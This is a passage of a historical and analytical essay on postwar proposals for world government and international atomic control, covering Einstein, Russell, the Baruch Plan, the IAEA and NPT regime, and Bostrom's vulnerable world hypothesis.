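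In his open letter, Einstein added that the partial government should include at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas. The United States alone accounted for roughly half of the world's manufacturing in 1947, so without the Soviet Union such a body would have consisted largely of the United States and its friends. Einstein insisted that it must never act as an alliance against everyone else, but Soviet leaders had no way to be sure that it wouldn't.

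### Russell and government by force

The British government had jailed Russell in 1918 for his writing against the First World War. Three days after Hiroshima, he was working on "The Bomb and Civilization", which a Glasgow newspaper published on 18 August 1945. In the essay, available in the Bertrand Russell Research Centre's edition, he considered three ways a single authority might come about.

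The first was an international authority, created by consent, with the sole power to make atomic bombs. It would take over all uranium and existing bomb factories and keep enough troops to guard them. Russell preferred this but called it Utopian, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up the means of exterminating the other.

The second was American force. The United States could use its temporary monopoly to disarm every country that would not enter a close military alliance with it. He thought this might require one or two wars, but expected them to be brief. He feared that "respect for international justice" would stop Washington from doing this. If both options failed, he hoped that one power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to impose peace on the rest.

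The Research Centre's edition traces the article's idea of an American-imposed world government back to the end of the First World War. On 1 September 1945, Russell told a correspondent, Gamel Brenan, that a preventive war was the only way to save the world, but that he would never advocate one. In October, according to BRACERS, the catalogue of his correspondence, he sent the publisher Henry Luce an article called "What America Could Do with the Atomic Bomb" and asked him to read it even if Luce did not want to print it.

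Over the next three years Russell repeatedly proposed that the Western powers offer the Soviet Union international control of atomic weapons and threaten war if it refused. By May 1948 he had clearly stopped expecting such a war to be brief. He wrote that month to Walter Marseille, an American supporter of this policy, that the Soviet army might overrun western Europe and do irreparable damage there, but that the war would still be worth fighting.

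The small American arsenal also made a quick victory doubtful. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, and each took a specialist team days to assemble. The United States could have destroyed several Soviet cities, but it had already sent home most of the army it would have needed to occupy and disarm the Soviet Union.

Russell and Einstein disagreed about how to deal with the Soviet Union. In November 1947, Einstein sent objections to Russell's article "Still Time for Good Sense". Russell accepted two of the changes but dismissed the hope of conciliating the Soviet government as wishful thinking (*BRACERS Record Detail for 76414*). He said he had held this view of the regime since he visited Russia in 1920. In a June 1948 statement, Einstein still maintained that a conflict with the Soviet Union would be unnecessary as well as disastrous (Einstein,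 1948).

Each had found the weak point in the other's plan. If world government requires consent, any great power can veto it. Imposing it by force removes the veto, but may require the war that world government was meant to prevent. It also leaves one state dominant, and that state's leaders decide whether to share power later. Einstein thought that a world government set up by the victor of a war could last only through "the permanent militarization of the human race".

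In 1953 Russell said that communists had invented the story that he had supported a preventive war. In a 1959 BBC interview with John Freeman, he admitted that he had favoured threatening war and said he did not regret it. He said he had expected the Soviet Union to give way, but that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. Russell could fairly distinguish between threatening a war and wanting one, but that does not make the policy much safer, because the outcome would have depended on Stalin's response.

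Hydrogen bombs changed Bertrand Russell's mind about the policy of threatening war. Once both sides had them, carrying out the threat could kill everyone, including the people it was supposed to protect. The Bertrand Russell Research Centre recounts that in April 1954, soon after the Castle Bravo test, a correspondent named David Lewes urged him to speak about the new weapons on the BBC. Russell broadcast "Man's Peril" that December and later turned the talk into a manifesto, which Einstein signed in the last days of his life.

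*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) asked readers to think of themselves only as members of a species "whose continued existence is in doubt". It called on governments to renounce war and warned that abolishing war would require distasteful limits on national sovereignty. The eleven signatories included the French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose support Russell wanted so that the appeal would not look Western. Joliot-Curie added a note that all states must agree to the limits on sovereignty. The manifesto contained no plan for a world government and no threat, which is probably why people on both sides of the Cold War could sign it.

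### The movement and its constitutions

In October 1945 Einstein joined Senator J. William Fulbright, the former Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts and the novelist Thomas Mann in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to Teaching Social Studies. Several small American groups merged in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists, which peaked at about 47,000 members in 1949. Sister groups in Europe and elsewhere formed an international movement in Montreux, Switzerland, later in 1947. In Paris the former American bomber pilot Garry Davis gave up his citizenship, interrupted a session of the UN General Assembly and registered hundreds of thousands of people as world citizens.

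Sympathy for world government went well beyond the movement's members. In a Gallup poll of August 1946, 54 per cent of Americans wanted to turn the UN into a world government with control over all armed forces, including their own, and 24 per cent opposed this. In June 1949 more than ninety members of the House of Representatives, among them John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution that made developing the UN into a world federation a fundamental aim of American foreign policy. Both houses held hearings, but neither passed it.

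It was easy to support world government while nobody had to accept a particular constitution. Supporters also had different motives, and those who wanted to include the Soviet Union could give pollsters the same answer as those who wanted to isolate it. Lovin, in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, quotes Reinhold Niebuhr's remark that much of the enthusiasm for world government was "explicitly anti-Russian".

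The federalists disagreed about how much power a world government needed. Minimalists wanted it to control weapons and enforce peace, and to leave everything else to states. Maximalists argued that people would not obey it for long if it only protected the existing distribution of wealth and territory. But every extra power would give states another reason not to join, and a bad world government another means of abuse.

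A committee at the University of Chicago produced the best-known maximalist design, the *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (1948). The committee's president was Robert Hutchins, who ran the university, and its secretary was the Italian-born writer Giuseppe Antonio Borgese. Under the draft, voters would elect a convention with one delegate for every million people. The delegates would meet in nine regional groups to choose a legislative council of 99 members, and the full convention would elect a president for six years. This government would command the world's armed forces, limit national militias, levy taxes, issue money, regulate trade between states and have the final say on border changes. Earth, water, air and energy would become the common property of humanity. As safeguards, the committee added a supreme court and an official called the Tribune of the People, who would defend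 minorities and individuals against the government.

Ten years later two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, published a much narrower plan in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). They proposed to rewrite the UN Charter so that all states would disarm in stages, under inspection, until they had only lightly armed police. A UN Peace Force of up to 600,000 full-time soldiers would be the only army, and no country could supply more than a small share of them. The plan would abolish the veto and base votes in the General Assembly on population, with a maximum of 30 for each of the largest countries. It would also cap the UN's revenue at 2 per cent of world output.

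Clark and Sohn left taxation of individuals, trade and most other matters to national governments, so their UN would have had far fewer powers than the Chicago government. But it would still have had military supremacy, which mattered most to the great powers. A disarmed United States or Soviet Union could not have resisted the Peace Force, and might have been outvoted on how to use it. Because a state might hide some nuclear weapons, even this plan for complete disarmament let the Peace Force obtain its own from a UN nuclear authority if anyone used such weapons or was about to.

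### Whose government would it be?

In 1947 the Moscow magazine *New Times* published *Dr Einstein's Mistaken Notions*, a sharp reply to Einstein by four leading Soviet scientists: Alexander Frumkin, Abram Ioffe, Nikolai Semyonov and Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They argued that a world government would be a cover for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies. They said that wealth decided elections in the West, that most colonial peoples could not vote freely, and that the Soviet Union would be in a permanent minority. They thought the proposal to go ahead without the Soviet Union was even worse, since it would set up a hostile bloc under a noble name.

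Under Stalin, none of the four could have published a defence of world government, and Vavilov's brother, a geneticist, had died in a Soviet prison in 1943. The letter is therefore poor evidence of their private beliefs but better evidence of their government's position, which mattered because a world government by consent needed Soviet agreement.

Einstein answered in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1948, and the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which he chaired, printed both texts together. He agreed that capitalism had serious faults, but found it odd that people who strongly opposed anarchy in economic life defended it in international affairs, where unlimited sovereignty left every state free to go to war. He denied that the United States was bent on world domination, and repeated that he saw no way to remove the danger other than world government.

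This did not really answer the objection about minorities. A state that expects to lose most votes has good reason to fear a government it can't leave, even if the voting is fair. In his open letter, Einstein expected the Soviet Union to demand guarantees against always being in the minority. The most obvious guarantee would have been a veto, but he wanted to free the UN from it. Clark and Sohn's ceiling of 30 votes would have reduced the influence of the most populous countries without letting any of them block a decision.

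### Does government need an existing community?

On the Western side of the Cold War, Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian who wrote widely on foreign policy, also objected to world government. After a thousand prominent people petitioned the president to call a world constitutional convention, he complained in *World Community and World Government* that they had imagined an ideal solution without dealing with human nature as it is. He gave his fullest reasons in "The Illusion of World Government" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1949).

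His first point was that people cannot create a government simply by deciding to have one, although a conqueror can impose one. Communities have usually held together for a long time before anyone writes their constitution. The Americans of 1787 set out to form "a more perfect Union", so they already had some kind of union. They also had a common language and had fought a war of independence. Advocates of world government instead pictured states signing a social contract, as individuals do in some political theories.

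Niebuhr also argued that governments can do only a limited amount to unite a community. Police can deal with a few lawbreakers when most people accept the law. If a third of the population rejects it, sending in the police starts a civil war. In 1949 the world had little to unite it apart from trade, some shared moral beliefs and the fear of destruction. He doubted that fear would help much. Peoples have often united against a common enemy, but he knew of no case in which they had formed a community because they feared one another.

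Einstein was relying on that fear. In 1945 he suggested that the bomb might "intimidate the human race into bringing order into its international affairs". By 1947 he no longer thought reason and fear were enough, and wrote that the cause needed the zeal of a religion.

Hutchins had a better reply. He argued that institutions help to create the communities they govern. Living under the United States Constitution had taught Americans to support it, so waiting for a world community before starting a world government could mean waiting forever. Western Europe's experience since then partly supports both men. France and West Germany began to share institutions in 1951, six years after the war, and cooperation and trust grew together. But they began with coal and steel, faced a common Soviet threat and had American protection. More than seventy years later, the members of the European Union still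 command their own armies, the power that Einstein wanted states to give up first.

Niebuhr's objection applies most strongly to a government that needs willing obedience from billions of people in many areas of life, like the one the Chicago committee proposed. It is weaker against an agency with one narrow task. Inspectors can count centrifuges in a country whose citizens feel no loyalty to the agency, as long as the country's government lets them in.

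### Why the movement declined

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened faster than the federalists could recruit supporters. In November 1947 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had founded the Emergency Committee with Einstein, wrote an open letter to Stalin. He gave it little chance of success but thought that only a "miracle" could now prevent another war, according to a radio script from that month in the UC San Diego Library. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948 and tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. In April 1949 the United States and eleven other countries founded NATO. Many people who had wanted a partial world government for protection against the Soviet Union now had an alliance that protected them without their governments giving up sovereignty.

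The Korean War did the most damage to the movement, because after June 1950 Americans were fighting communist armies and support for merging with communist states looked disloyal. Anti-communist campaigners attacked the federalists, several state legislatures withdrew resolutions in favour of world government, and the United World Federalists lost members quickly. The Emergency Committee gradually disbanded from 1950. Many of its members kept campaigning against nuclear war, and some later took part in the Pugwash conferences, meetings of scientists from both blocs that grew out of the 1955 manifesto.

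Accusations of disloyalty explain why the movement shrank so quickly in the United States, but it would probably have failed anyway. Campaigners had persuaded many citizens but hardly any of the people who commanded armies. By 1947 the Soviet government had rejected world government on principle, and no American administration ever offered to put its forces under a world authority.

### Did sovereignty lead to atomic war?

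Campaigners such as Einstein and Russell correctly predicted that sovereign states would go on fighting, but they wrongly assumed that these wars would be atomic. In Korea, the United States accepted a stalemate rather than use its large nuclear advantage, even though Soviet pilots were secretly flying against American ones. Neither side used nuclear weapons when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, or when India and Pakistan fought in 1999, a year after both had tested them.

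The prediction that atomic war would come "sooner or later" without a world government could still prove right, but most of the campaigners were not thinking of centuries. Einstein rejected gradual steps because he believed there was no time for them, and Russell spoke of a few years. Suppose they put the chance of atomic war without a world government at about one in two per decade. If they were right, the chance of avoiding it for the eight decades since 1945 was about 0.4 per cent (0.5⁸), so an estimate that high was almost certainly wrong. The record does not rule out much lower estimates, such as 1 per cent a year.

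Einstein also predicted in his open letter that no nation would give "more than lip service" to arms treaties while it considered such weapons vital to its security. The United States and the Soviet Union, both fully sovereign, later did much more than that. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them while each other's inspectors watched. But the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and no authority above the two states could decide who was right or keep either of them in.

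## What became of the plan to put atomic energy under international control?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to give an international body control of atomic energy, including those bombs. This was a much smaller step towards central authority than Einstein wanted, and the United States never offered to join a world state.

The negotiations took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed on the commission's terms in Moscow a month earlier. As Wu recounts in *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, Soviet diplomats wanted the commission to answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The Americans wanted it to proceed in stages, so that they would not have to share sensitive information before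 safeguards existed. Each side accepted the other's condition, but the talks later broke down largely over the veto and the stages.

### Why the American planners distrusted inspection

Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, chaired a committee to work out the American position. It relied on five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The most influential was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The department published their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March 1946.

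The consultants thought a ban on atomic bombs, checked by inspectors, would fail if every country could develop atomic energy. Fuel for a power station and explosive for a bomb require much the same ore, plants and skills, so inspectors would often have to judge what a plant's owners intended. A government could also divert material at any point between the mine and the reactor, so inspectors would have to watch every point.

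That would take a great many foreign inspectors, whose presence, the consultants wrote, would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". Good physicists would not want to work as police, so the inspectors would fall behind the people they were inspecting. The consultants worried most about rivalry, because a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own, and each country's peaceful plants would give the others grounds for suspicion.

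### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority would own and run the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, the plants that separate the explosive kind of uranium, and the reactors that make plutonium. It would also do research, including on weapons, so that its staff would recognise a new way to make a bomb before anyone used it. The consultants hoped that this interesting work would attract scientists who would not join an agency that only did policing.

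International ownership would have removed the need to judge a country's intentions, because if only the Authority could mine uranium, any national mine would break the treaty, whatever the ore was for. The violation would also come at the earliest stage of bomb-making, when other countries still had time to respond. The Authority would still need some inspectors to look for hidden mines and plants, but the consultants thought a secret programme, from mine to bomb, would be too large to conceal.

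The Authority would license governments and companies to carry out the activities that the consultants considered safe. These included running power stations on "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with other isotopes so that it would not readily explode. Denaturing was the weakest technical part of the plan. The consultants admitted that a skilled country could reverse the process, and nobody has since found a practical way to make the plutonium from power stations useless for bombs.

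The Authority would spread its own plants over several countries, in what the consultants called a strategic balance. A government that seized the plants on its territory would have to expel the international staff, which would alert everyone at once. It would find no finished bombs, because the Authority would not keep any, and the consultants estimated that it would need about a year to make enough to be a serious threat. Other governments could use that year to attack with conventional weapons, or could take over the plants on their own soil and start from roughly the same position. One of the planners gave the example of a ruler of "Ruritania" whose soldiers seize his country's atomic plant, making it the first target for other countries' bombers.

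A year's warning would be most useful against a minor power. If the Soviet Union or the United States seized the plants, other countries could stop the seizure only by starting a third world war. Lilienthal conceded that the plan could only provide warning, and he and Acheson maintained that absolute security was unattainable.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, mainly because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan. The version he presented to the commission on 14 June 1946 kept the Authority but added penalties, up to and including war, for any state that made a bomb, seized a plant or obstructed the Authority. No member of the Security Council would be able to veto these penalties.

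Acheson's committee and the consultants had unanimously opposed adding penalties, which they considered unworkable. The United States had itself insisted on the veto a year earlier, when governments were drafting the UN Charter, because it would not let other countries order its troops into a war. Baruch thought atomic weapons justified an exception to the veto. He told the commission that "to delay may be to die" and put the warning time at between three months and a year, too little for a long debate.

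Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the other governments would have to decide whether to fight it, and they could do so whatever happened in the Security Council. This criticism seems right. Removing the veto would have added little to anyone's security, and the proposal to remove it let Soviet delegates defend a principle of the Charter instead of explaining why they objected to foreign control of their uranium.

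Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. He gave no dates, but Acheson had already left the timing to the American government. The consultants had not wanted to discuss stages, fearing that it would imply distrust of the Soviet Union, and added a section on them only because Acheson's committee insisted. In July Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

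The plan's first stage was to be a survey of the world's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about later technologies such as AI. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), they count the survey among Baruch's changes and call it a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have revealed its deposits while the United States gave up almost nothing and could still withdraw. But according to Wu, the consultants' earlier plan also began with a survey of raw materials, so Baruch inherited the problem.

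Baruch's plan centralised ownership less than the original plan did. Mining companies had lobbied him, and an engineer on his team doubted that any agency could manage all the world's mines. Baruch therefore proposed giving the Authority a deliberately vague "dominion" over uranium, while companies and governments continued to mine it under supervision. Leaving more mining in national hands would require more inspection, which the consultants had designed the original plan to avoid.

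### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days after Baruch's speech by proposing a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. A committee would then consider how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. In July he said that the inspection Baruch wanted was incompatible with sovereignty. Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic visits to plants that a government had declared, but they refused to have inspectors stationed permanently in the country and conceded almost nothing on searches for hidden plants.

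Each proposal required the other side to take the larger risk first. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months and then negotiated for inspections with little left to offer in return. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to admit foreigners and show them its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs and the aircraft to deliver them. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

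At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the count includes twelve members and the Council then had only eleven.) An agreement without the Soviet Union was worthless, so the abstentions amounted to a veto. Baruch resigned soon afterwards.

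The talks continued for almost three more years. The majority worked out the plan in great detail, down to the warrants that inspectors would need for a search. Early in 1947 the Soviet Union proposed letting the control agency take some decisions by majority vote. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who later wrote a history of the talks, thought this offer worth exploring, but the Americans did not pursue it. The commission declared a deadlock in May 1948, and the Soviet Union vetoed its reports in the Security Council that summer. The General Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

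### Why did the plan fail?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and that removing one would probably not have changed the outcome.

Stalin's determination to have a bomb is the hardest of these to dismiss. After Hiroshima he committed fully to building one, and he opposed any foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, but added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. This suggests that the Soviet decision depended partly on what Stalin expected of the Americans. Historians also know much less about the Soviet discussions than about the American ones.

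The Americans did give Stalin grounds for doubt. On 1 July 1946, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of empty warships at Bikini Atoll. Most of its army had already gone home, and it was relying on the bomb to offset the large Soviet forces in Europe, so giving up the bomb would have weakened its military position. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda. They think the Soviet Union was also negotiating for propaganda, and to learn about the American programme.

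Historians disagree about Baruch's motives. Zaidi and Dafoe mostly follow Gregg Herken, and suggest that Baruch wanted credit for the plan, protection for the United States if it collapsed, and freedom for private companies. Shane Maddock regards the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. In *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), Summerscales quotes Oppenheimer's judgment that Baruch had offered "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". The consultants themselves seem to have believed that their plan could work, but they did not control what the government did with it.

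Secrecy did damage on both sides. Many Americans believed that the bomb depended on a single secret, and Congress pressed Truman not to give it away, even though the government had published an outline of the science in August 1945. The Soviet secret police translated the outline and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet secrecy also left American officials guessing how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought it might need twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, said three or four, and it took four. Officials who believed Groves's estimate had little reason to make concessions in 1946.

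The Soviet government had a different reason for secrecy. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme and how weak the war had left the country. Even two honest governments would have faced this problem if only one of them had the bomb.

Distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union made agreement harder. They were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran when Canada revealed in early 1946 that a Soviet spy ring had been collecting atomic information. Katherine Sibley argues that the spying undermined American trust in the Soviet Union, while Herken thinks it had little influence on policy.

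They also disagree about whether better diplomacy could have saved the plan. Wu criticises American officials for designing a system that would work in theory while hardly asking whether the Soviet Union could accept it. She mentions an argument that Stalin might have tolerated some inspectors if the United States had recognised Soviet control of eastern Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe think saving the plan would have taken a far larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of equal strength. The evidence about Stalin supports their view. A more skilful negotiator could have dropped the clause on the veto and offered dates for disarmament, but would still have had to ask Stalin to let foreigners run the Soviet Union's uranium mines.

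Even a signed agreement might not have lasted. The consultants had assumed that rich uranium ore was rare enough for one agency to manage, but prospectors soon found it in many more places. Summerscales writes that by the 1950s controlling the mines was no longer practical.

### What governments did instead

American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Meanwhile, governments gradually built a looser system of control.

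In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share reactor technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. His offer led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in 1957. The IAEA relies on inspection, the method that the consultants rejected in 1946, rather than running the world's mines and reactors as the Atomic Development Authority would have. Governments and companies operate the plants and declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the accounts, take measurements, seal containers and install cameras.

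Some of their doubts were justified. A large reprocessing plant can extract about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel, and the IAEA assumes that a first bomb could take as little as 8 kilograms. A measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors cannot rely on accounts alone. In Iraq, they checked the material that Saddam Hussein's government declared and missed a large secret programme, part of it at a site they regularly visited. They discovered it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Many governments have since given the agency wider rights to visit undeclared sites, but granting these rights is voluntary.

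The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the inspectors a much larger task. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, and in return they may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Almost every state has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never did.

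A member may leave the treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them. Baruch had worried about this use of the veto, but his clause against it probably would not have helped much, because a majority vote would not have made Russia or China enforce sanctions they opposed.

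Countries that sell nuclear equipment added controls of their own. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will export and under what conditions. The controls make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, but smugglers can evade them. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before the United States and Britain exposed his network in 2003 and 2004.

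Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have built them, but both had American protection. The United States also used its allies' dependence to press South Korea to drop a weapons programme in the 1970s and Taiwan to close one in 1988. This was closer to dominance by one state than to international control, though it worked only on governments that needed American help.

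### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and had sent them all to Russia by 1996.

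The spread of nuclear weapons has also slowed. Five countries acquired them in the 19 years from 1945 to 1964. Five more, counting South Africa, did so over the next 42 years, and none has followed since North Korea's test in 2006.

The treaty explains at most part of the difference between the nine countries that have nuclear weapons and the twenty-five Kennedy warned of. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and described what might happen if governments did nothing. Many countries that could have built a bomb had little wish to, and they were the easiest to persuade to sign. Determined countries, such as India and Pakistan, stayed outside. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence that outside pressure stopped programmes that might have succeeded, but that pressure came from the United States rather than the IAEA.

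Even so, the record counts against the fourth step of the race thesis, that only centralisation can close the gap. In 1948 the majority on the UN commission said it saw no alternative to states sharing their sovereignty over atomic energy. States shared far less of it than the majority wanted, yet far fewer of them have the bomb than Kennedy feared. Inspectors with no power to force entry, a treaty that members may leave, and pressure from a powerful ally together achieved much of what the planners of 1946 thought only an international owner could.

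These partial controls did much less about existing weapons. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would eventually have left no country with a bomb, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep theirs. The world's arsenals kept growing until 1986, and no outside body could have made the two largest nuclear powers reduce their arsenals. A war between great powers, which Einstein and Russell feared most, therefore remained possible.

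The controls also benefited from a physical limit. No amount of knowledge can produce a bomb without uranium, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in Summerscales's account. Uranium ore turned out to be fairly easy to find, but less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the kind that explodes, and a bomb normally needs a concentration of about 90 per cent. Reaching that concentration takes specialised machines that few companies make. The alternative, plutonium, requires a reactor and a heavily shielded chemical plant. Inspectors can count these machines, reactors and plants, and suppliers can refuse to sell them.

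Better technology has already made uranium enrichment easier to hide. The main American enrichment plant of the Second World War covered more than 40 acres, whereas the Iranian centrifuge plant that Western governments revealed in 2009 fitted inside a mountain near Qom. If somebody invented a way to enrich uranium in an ordinary workshop, inspectors would have far more places to search and suppliers might have no specialized equipment to withhold.

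## Why does Bostrom argue that dangerous inventions may require global governance?

Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because the material for a bomb is hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

In Bostrom's story, Leo Szilard, who really did think of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers an easy method of building a nuclear bomb and tries to keep it secret. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without giving a reason, which would reveal the secret. If the American government closes physics departments, some of the dismissed physicists work out why. Scientists abroad discover the method for themselves. After a few cities have burned, governments confiscate glass and batteries,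 raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

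### The hypothesis

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is, informally, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

The *semi-anarchic default condition* is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features:

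1. States have a limited capacity for *preventive policing*. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out a forbidden act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
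3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. World output fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold well below extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic political change. He thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could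 prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

Bostrom's hypothesis does not depend on the race thesis's claim that destructive power is growing faster than governance capacity. Governance capacity could grow faster than destructive power for a century and still be inadequate when somebody discovered an easy way to destroy cities. The disputed trends in warhead numbers and war deaths are therefore weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

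### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who would want to cause it (the "apocalyptic residual") are enough to cause devastation. The more harm a weapon can do, the less easy it has to be to make. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions in that year, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

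In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". Many strategists believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when each superpower could strike back after any attack, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find. If submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches impossible to detect, whichever side attacked first would have come through fairly well, so each government might have attacked because it feared that the other was about to. Deterrence would have failed even though neither government contained anyone from the apocalyptic residual.

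A Type-2b vulnerability involves many people, none of whom can do much damage alone. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so that the world warms by 15 or 20 degrees rather than about 3. Each driver or factory owner still gains a little from burning fuel, but their combined emissions devastate civilisation.

The last kind, Type-0, is an accident that nobody foresees. A physics experiment might destroy the planet by creating strange matter, a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but their calculations could contain a mistake. For example, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb assumed that only one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute to the explosion, but the other contributed more.

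Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if people who were cooperating well would have done the same thing. Suppose the leaders of the American bomb project had found a 1 per cent chance that their first test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of research to be sure. They might have carried out the test anyway because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. This would be a Type-2a case, because rivalry would have been to blame rather than bad luck.

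### Why not stop inventing, or restrict the dangerous parts?

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. His main argument for the last two is that the first two are insufficient.

Halting invention completely would require nearly everyone in the world to stop, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build. But he expects this approach mostly to delay the danger. It can't solve the problem if defence remains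 much harder than attack even after the technologies for both have matured.

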